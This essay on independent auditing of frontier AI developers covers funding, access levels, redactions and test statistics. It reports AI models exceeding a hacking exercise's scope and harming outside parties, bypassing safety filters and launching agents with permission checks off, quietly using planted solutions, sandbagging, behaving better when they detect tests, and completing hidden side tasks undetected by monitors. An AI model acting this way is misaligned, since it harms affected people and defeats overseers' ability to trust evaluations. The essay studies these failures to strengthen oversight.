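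A consulting firm of Accenture's size can afford to lose a client more easily than a research group with a few dozen staff. It also presumably wants to sell evaluations to other developers and has a reputation to protect, and its experience of how businesses use AI may help it find problems that a research lab would miss. But Anthropic's October terms give evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. If this includes Accenture, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic has weaker publication rights than METR, which takes no money from the company.

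### The case against payment by the audited company

Readers want an accurate report, but the company being audited wants a favorable one and decides whether to hire the auditor again. This can affect the result even without bribery. Auditors who interpret ambiguous evidence generously may get more contracts than those known for being difficult, and after some years the surviving firms will tend to be the generous ones. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of new payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

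The objection is probably more serious for AI than for an ordinary product test. If a laboratory measures whether a kettle overheats, someone else can repeat the measurement. A frontier AI auditor often has to judge evidence that has more than one plausible interpretation, so the client's preferences can have more influence on the conclusion.

It seems fair for the developer to pay for the checking, because it creates the risk and profits from the product. It also has the money now. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, according to its *Updates*, a large sum for a nonprofit but far less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend.

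Pooled funding is meant to keep those advantages. Several developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their computing power, and an independent board could select the auditors. A company that disliked a report would still owe its contribution and couldn't replace the auditor. The scheme depends on who appoints the board and whether companies can leave, since a voluntary pool gives its largest contributors considerable influence. Developers as a group might also prefer lenient auditors.

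Government funding would remove that problem but bring political pressure, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence. They also don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Some public money already goes to private auditors. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

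Most of METR's money comes from donations, including grants from foundations and pooled philanthropic funds. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers, who could be wealthy donors with a stake in how METR judges their employer. But other donors also have opinions and can stop giving, so an auditor funded by people who worry about AI catastrophe may face some pressure to find danger.

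Donations seem the best of these options for now, because they exist and don't give the audited company control of the budget. But they probably couldn't pay for repeated, deep audits of every frontier developer.

### Dependence without a fee

An unpaid auditor still depends on the company it audits. METR uses significant free model access from developers in its evaluations, research and engineering. More importantly, it can't produce its most valuable reports unless a developer lets its staff in and answers their questions. A company that wanted to punish a critical report could invite a different auditor next time.

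Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title question with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison fails because a bank supervisor acts for a government regulator and METR does not.

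The other main charge is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center, Constellation, which hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants, which would normally treat them as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

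METR's published record is the best evidence against the claim that it can't be critical. Its May 2026 review was critical, and Anthropic gave it more access a few months later. Its November finding about the warning threshold was also unfavorable. Gyges wrote in September, before that finding and the new access terms.

This record does not resolve the concern about revocable access. In both reviews METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, so neither conclusion gave Anthropic a strong reason to end the relationship. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor says that a valuable model is too dangerous to release. A contract would help in that case if it fixed a minimum term, required the company to give public reasons for ending it early, and let the assessor publish a final report.

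### Cooling-off periods, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections that would apply regardless of who pays for the audit. These include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period, which is a minimum wait before someone can move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Without this wait, an auditor might be lenient with a company that could soon employ them, or a developer's former employee might audit systems they helped build.

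Cooling-off periods can exclude needed expertise, because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked at the same handful of companies. A rule that kept every recent employee out of auditing would improve independence but might leave auditors unable to recognize a misleading answer. Barring people only from auditing their own former employer would be a reasonable compromise. Auditors would still need to disclose friendships or shared housing with the developer's staff and, in the closest cases, withdraw from the audit.

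Accreditation would help outsiders distinguish competent auditors from merely famous ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a program with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, so that a group could be recognized for cybersecurity work, for example, without implying expertise in biological weapons. An organization without all the necessary expertise could subcontract or join a consortium.

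An accreditor would have trouble assessing auditors of loss-of-control risk, because there is no accepted procedure to test them against. It could still check their finances, conflict-of-interest rules and protection of confidential material. Early accreditation would therefore be better evidence that an auditor is honest and careful than that its methods work.

Accredited auditors also need oversight after they start work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, and auditors could be held accountable in ways that include losing their accreditation. This would give auditors a reason to be strict that doesn't depend on the client's goodwill.

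A separate proposal is for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. Funding from AI companies would recreate the payment problem, because the companies being audited would help pay the people who evaluate their auditors. The proposal would be stronger if AI companies contributed through a pool they didn't control.

Cotra suggests a check that doesn't need a new institution. If evaluators explain their evidence and how they analyzed it, outside scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. An oversight board could also judge an audit much better with the full evidence than with the public version. Brundage and colleagues want full, unredacted reports to go to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. An oversight board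 should also get them, because a company could otherwise use redaction to protect a weak auditor as well as a trade secret.

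## Access and what must be taken on trust

An auditor can test only what the company lets it see. It has to take the company's word for everything else or leave it out, so readers need to know what access the auditor had before they decide how much to trust its conclusion.

### Kinds of access

Evaluators usually sort access to a model into three grades. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines black-box access as sending the model questions and seeing only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal components. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

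People don't use these labels consistently, so a list of what the auditor received is more useful than the label. Hurel and colleagues count access to the model's logits (the scores it gives to each possible next piece of text) as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues include logits in a package they call black-box.

The three grades also leave out most of the company. To check how a developer behaves, an auditor needs access to its records and staff as well.

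| What the auditor can use | A claim it helps to test | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot refuses to help with hacking | Whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request; anything about unreleased models |
| A special interface, with several versions of the model and the filters switched off | The model lacks a dangerous skill | Whether the company uses the same version; skills that the auditor's tests failed to draw out |
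| Model internals, such as the weights | The model isn't underperforming on purpose | What staff do with the model; whether the company has other models |
| Training records | Training used the stated amount of computing power | Whether the records are complete |
| Governance records, such as release checklists and incident reports | Managers signed off the required checks before release | Anything that nobody wrote down |
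| Staff | People make decisions the way the policy describes | What the interviewees don't know or don't want to say |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions of a model without safeguards such as filters, because this shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. An auditor who sees only the finished product can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with a good filter.

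An auditor needs several kinds of access to check most important claims. Suppose a developer says it would have held a model back if the model had passed a hacking test. The auditor would need the special interface to see whether the test was any good, governance records to see who could have stopped the release, and interviews to learn whether anyone at the company has ever used that power. Brundage and colleagues add that knowing who wrote a document and what incentives they had helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

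Auditors also need time, computing power and quick answers to their questions. An auditor with two days of full access to a model and nobody to explain the logs may well learn less than one with a month of ordinary access.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie an auditor's confidence to the auditor's access. A level describes how sure the auditor is of a conclusion, favorable or not. An auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

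AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system. The auditor tests several versions of it through a special interface, reads the documents the company provides, interviews key staff about who reports to whom, and largely trusts the company's formal statements. An AAL-1 audit can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the company's documents. It would miss abilities that only sophisticated methods can draw out, undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

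At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It re-runs a sample of the company's own tests, tests the model with all safeguards removed, and reads the records of release decisions. It interviews staff from safety, security, policy and product teams. It also checks that the model it is testing matches the deployed one by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' behavior. This should expose sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the parts it sampled represent the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so a secret training run could escape notice.

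High assurance, AAL-3, puts all the company's activities in scope. The auditor has white-box access to all models, can examine any system or decision, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. It also tracks the company's computing power closely enough to detect large undisclosed training runs. Most concealment would fail under these conditions. The auditor still has to assume that its monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor involved is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

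At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that a company with plenty of money and skill is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect facilities at short notice, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting unaccounted computing power. Engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and the auditors attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses. A company could deceive the auditors only with a completely new trick or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

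They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They give the following estimates of time, cost and readiness, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length of the work | Rough cost | When it might be possible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
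| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment soon |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment soon |

Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible at the time. One obstacle is compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power well enough to confirm what it did with its chips. They call this technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing power on trust. AAL-4 would also need logs across all the company's infrastructure that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and hardware that can produce proof of what it has been running.

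The missing institutions are just as serious a problem, and better software wouldn't supply them. AAL-3 requires accredited auditors, funding from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports.

### Why deception is the hardest thing to rule out

Random sampling is good at finding honest mistakes, but it can't find violations that have been deleted from the records. Suppose a company has made 1,000 decisions about using new models internally and broke its own policy in 20 of them. An auditor who picks 100 at random has roughly an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. If someone at the company deletes those 20 from the list before the auditor sees it, the chance is zero, even if the auditor checks all 980 that remain.

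To rule out deception, an auditor therefore has to show that the records are complete. It can't do that from the records alone, so it needs a source the company doesn't control. Such a source exists for many business claims, but the auditor still has to use it.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for three of those years EY had not directly asked a Singapore bank to confirm the large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself. A direct request to the bank might have exposed the fraud much earlier.

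A financial auditor can confirm a company's balances with its bank, but nobody outside a frontier AI developer keeps an official record of its training runs or of the models its staff use. Cloud providers know how much computing power they rent to a developer, which would be a useful cross-check, although some of them also invest in the developers they supply. Electricity bills and chip purchases could help too, but they would show only that the company ran a lot of chips, not what it ran on them.

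After its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. Such reviews still have value because they can catch carelessness and wishful thinking, which are probably more common than fraud. But an audit at the first two levels should give little reassurance to readers who suspect a company of lying.

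### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and by how much. It shows how much an outside group can learn with unusually good access, and how much it must still take on trust from the company.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work for one person. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

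*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes metrics on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw figures on headcount and staff use of AI.

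*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR otherwise got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

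The assessment doesn't fit neatly on the AAL scale. METR's eleven weeks of work with internal figures and staff interviews closely resembles AAL-2, but even AAL-1 includes hands-on testing. METR didn't use the models, so it couldn't re-run Anthropic's tests. Skipping hands-on testing was probably reasonable for this question. METR would have learned little about how quickly Anthropic had improved a model by trying it out for a few weeks, though doing so could have helped confirm the scores.

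### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. METR could date unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access, which put internal and public models on the same timeline.

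In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. This wider range is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval.

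METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The best models also score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so the tests can hardly distinguish them.

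Access to internal data made a difference here. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. Brinsa is more cautious, and writes that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

The scores for those models came from Anthropic, so METR was relying on evidence that the company could shape. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered them. The result was also awkward for the company, which had said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. But investors may like to hear that a company is accelerating, so Anthropic could also have had a reason to want a higher number.

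Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. The estimate is much weaker evidence about open-ended work, where results are hard to grade.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the 80% is a subjective judgment. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said AI had let people try many experiments they would once have skipped because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.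 METR believed causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, before AI's share grew.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own work, an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait for a long training run.

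### What the redactions removed

Most of METR's key evidence was redacted, and METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The AECI analysis is public, so readers can see its range and argue about its assumptions. The overall judgment of "about twice as fast" is harder to assess because it also rests on evidence that METR saw but readers can't see.

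The conclusion about bottlenecks has the least public evidence behind it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important statement in the assessment for anyone deciding how urgently to act. METR worded it carefully, but readers can't check the analysis behind it because Anthropic redacted that section.

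METR reports that Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that would help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details had commercial value and might teach competitors to work faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

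This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up too much, publishing ways to speed it up further could add to the danger. But good evidence of acceleration will often reveal how a company achieved it, so the same argument could justify removing almost anything informative on the subject. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

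Anthropic's August risk report shows that an honest redaction can still leave readers with the wrong impression. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but only readers of the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

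There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment on the parts nobody else can see. It took no payment from Anthropic. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Because the team changed its mind after seeing the evidence, its conclusion is more convincing than if it had found what it predicted, even though the evidence stays hidden.

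None of this replaces a second opinion. METR pointed out that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it has some reason to be polite about the redactions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer of them but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. A less confrontational option is for Anthropic to show the redacted evidence to another group of experts, who could then publish whether they agreed with METR.

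### Letting auditors in safely

Companies have a real security reason to limit access. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven kinds of risk. Someone could steal the model, for example, or use what they learned to reproduce its abilities. An evaluator might expose secrets by accident, lose a password to an attacker, or keep access after the job ends. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in stressing these dangers, but the list seems reasonable. An auditing firm with the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for spies.

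The simplest precaution against leaks is to have auditors work on the company's premises, or on laptops that the company issues and monitors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest copying a practice from company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads a competitor's confidential documents and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Contracts can also penalize leaks.

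A company that monitors the auditor can see which tests the auditor runs, and could prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure evaluation environments in which the auditor can't take the model and the company can't observe or influence the tests.

Engineers can build such an environment with a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The model and the auditor's questions go in, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but by January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems not in real use. Running a full frontier model this way would take much more work.

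An AI system could read documents that are too sensitive to share and summarize them for the auditor. This might have helped with some of Anthropic's records, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, which would be hard to do if the audited company had also built the system.

Some security measures also make the audit worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend established principles such as need-to-know, under which people see only what their task requires. Brundage and colleagues mention a related arrangement in which different auditors assess different parts of a company. Both limit the damage from a leak, but the auditors may then all miss a problem that spans several teams. At AAL-3 the auditor is supposed to be able to follow any concern wherever it leads, which is hard to combine with strict need-to-know. A sensible compromise might be to let a small lead team see everything on site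 and give the specialists narrower access.

Secure access helps the auditor see more evidence but does little to inform the public. METR had already seen the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, so a better enclave would not have led to any of it appearing in the published assessment.

Companies will still refuse some requests. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle such disputes quickly, and auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Under existing standards for financial audits, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about a material item qualifies its opinion or declines to give one. For AI audits, a good start would be to list refused requests at the front of each report, with the company's reason for each.

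## What tests, records and interviews can prove

An auditor needs much less evidence to prove that something is wrong than to show that nothing is. One well-documented failure proves that a flaw exists, but clean tests, however many, can only put an upper limit on how often a flaw could occur under the conditions tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) documented such a failure in 2026, while testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the hacking safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off.

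This incident is enough to show, without statistics, that Mythos 5 can do such things. Incidents like it also changed a much broader conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

The nine runs don't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Even for this exercise, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%, if the runs were independent. An auditor who read only five of the 43 transcripts, picked at random, would have had a 29% chance of missing all nine.

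The asymmetry also applies to records and public statements. One email telling staff to skip a required test proves a breach of policy, but a hundred compliant emails don't prove that no breach occurred. METR needed only one blank survey answer to show that Anthropic had misreported its staff's views in the February risk report. A single counterexample refutes a claim that something "never" happens, but not a claim that it "rarely" does.

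Before reporting a supposed failure, auditors should check that the transcript is genuine and that the action broke a rule that applied.

### How much a clean result rules out

If a model fails at a fixed rate *p* and an auditor runs *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

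| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model is safe. The true rate might be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from other rates well below the bound.

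An auditor may be able to afford three million trials if each is a one-line question, but three million hour-long trials of an AI agent would add up to about 340 years of running time. Many agents can run at once, but few auditors could pay for that much running time. So for long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most, testing alone can't rule out rare failures.

Anthropic's checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, illustrate the usual sample sizes. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from tests on chemical and biological weapons and 300 from hacking tests. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, these results allow for sandbagging in up to 0.6% of the weapons transcripts and 1% of the hacking transcripts. If the grader could recognize sandbagging, this is enough to show that it didn't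 distort the average score much.

If the grader catches only half the cases, both bounds double. Grader models are probably worst at detecting subtle sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one.

Monitoring real use can find behavior that a test of ordinary size would miss. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test with 1,000 trials would miss it about 90% of the time, and an auditor would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

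### What the rule of three assumes

The rule of three gives the right answer only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. AI audits often fail all three conditions.

The AISI exercise shows how much a test's setup can affect its results. Without internet access, the same model couldn't have affected anyone outside, so a tester counting outside effects would have found none in all 43 runs. That result would have been badly misleading if applied to a model with a browser, even though it was accurate for a sealed network. An auditor should therefore get a description of how people use the system, including the tools it has access to, before choosing tests.

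Trials are not independent when they are near-copies of each other. If an auditor runs each of 50 prompts 20 times, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the 1,000 results amount to only 50 independent trials. When no failures are observed, this raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.3% to about 6%.

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 has a mild version of this problem. It consisted of about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios, and two AI investigators each explored most scenarios once. If a behavior never appeared, the bound on its rate would be about 730 in a million if the investigations were fully independent, but about 1,430 in a million if the two investigators always got the same result. The correct bound is presumably in between.

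### Models that recognize tests

The last assumption, that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, is the hardest to check. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and they have been getting better at it.

The usual way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts of both and ask which are which. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model works as an agent.

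Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure what models can recognize when prompted, which may be more than they notice by themselves. The scores are also valid only if the models answered honestly. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer among Anthropic's strongest models, so current models would probably score higher.

Counting how often a model says it might be in a test gives much lower figures, but a model can recognize a test without saying so. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 10–15% of behavioral audits in 2025, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Another forum post, *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 voices such suspicions about 21% of the time but picks out the test 79% of the time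 when shown a test and a real transcript side by side.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. Anthropic has used similar tools on its own audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) gives these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

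A model's recognition that it is being tested invalidates the test only if it changes what the model does. The evidence that it does is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more, which suggests that it had been behaving better because it suspected a test. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

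Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may go along with a harmful request because it sees no real consequences. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 appeared to realize that someone was testing whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. An auditor therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

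Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 1,000 clean trials, only the other 200 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behavior in real situations rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it recognizes every test, the trials provide no bound. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation, which was probably more useful than publishing a clean result nobody could interpret.

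A model could also evade testing by misbehaving so rarely that a small test would miss it. Anthropic tested a harmless version of this by instructing models to take a certain action 1% of the time, with 4,000 samples per setting. A model that followed the instruction would have taken the action about 40 times in each setting. When the models had to find their own source of randomness, none of them took the action at all, so they apparently can't yet do this without help. When the prompt supplied a random string, Mythos 5.1 did take the action, but less than 1% of the time. Anthropic notes that this lower rate is not reassuring, because a test of fixed size is less likely to catch a rarer action.

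Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a recognition score next to each test result, so that readers would at least know which clean results to discount. Logs of real use are better evidence where an auditor can get them.

### Skills that a test fails to draw out

Tests of dangerous skills have the same asymmetry. If a model writes a working attack, the test proves it can write that attack. If it doesn't, the model may lack the skill, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, given the model too little time or the wrong tools, or tested a version trained to refuse. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance, and they call a result "under-elicited" when it falls short of that performance.

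The choice of prompt can greatly change a test's results. In one test in the Mythos 5.1 system card, the model does an ordinary job on a real Linux machine while trying to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic used an automated search to find the most effective prompts. With these, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off, and 13% with it on. The search markedly raised the success rates of every model in the comparison except Claude Sonnet 5, so an auditor with only the standard prompt would have reported much lower rates for most of them.

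The best prompt for one model may also be poor for another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a set of questions that worked well on one model lowered other models' measured ability to recognize tests by up to 0.08. An auditor who reuses last year's prompts on this year's model could mistake the resulting drop in score for a real decline in ability.

Tests can also be too easy. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did so well that METR couldn't use them to estimate an upper limit on its abilities. Five months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

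Even a successful result needs checking, because a model can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Anthropic gave models coding tasks where the files already contained the solution, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. An auditor should read the transcript behind an impressive result before reporting a new ability.

A finding that a model lacks a skill is only as reliable as the testers' attempt to elicit it. The audit report should state how long the testers tried, which tools and prompts they used, and whether the results were still improving when they stopped.

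### Records and interviews

Records have one advantage over tests of a model: an auditor can check all of them, because their number is fixed. If a company made 40 release decisions last year, the auditor can read all 40 files. If the auditor finds no problems, that is a fact about those files rather than an estimate, though it still depends on the set of files being complete.

A signed checklist proves that someone signed it, but to show that the tests behind it were any good, the auditor has to examine the tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between re-running a test and reviewing its design. Re-running a test can expose coding errors, biased scoring, or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. Reviewing its design can show that a hacking exercise actually measures puzzle-solving, or that a test about biological weapons measures general knowledge of microbiology.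 Neither can replace the other, because a reproducible test may measure the wrong thing, and a well-designed test may have a bug that appears only when someone runs it.

Interviews are weaker evidence than records, but they can lead the auditor to things nobody wrote down. A statement that is awkward for the employer usually deserves more weight than a favorable one, because an engineer has little reason to invent a skipped test but may say everything went well out of loyalty or ignorance. Auditors can learn more by interviewing two people separately about the same decision and comparing both accounts with the record.

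### METR's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1

In an evaluation published on September 1, 2026, METR assessed how capable Mythos 5.1 was at AI research and development, using all these types of evidence except internal company records. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of the company's AI R&D Intel team. It also drew on its own earlier work and on another source that it couldn't disclose.

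METR's own tests were a supplement. It had ten business days of access to the model, with the model's reasoning visible, and used three tasks:

- Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report;
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition in AI research;
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning.

Mythos 5.1 generally beat public models on these tasks. It did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the speedrun, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the model's training for similar tasks. It did worse than experts on the other two tasks, which require more judgment. The Anthropic researcher had described the same weakness in the interview.

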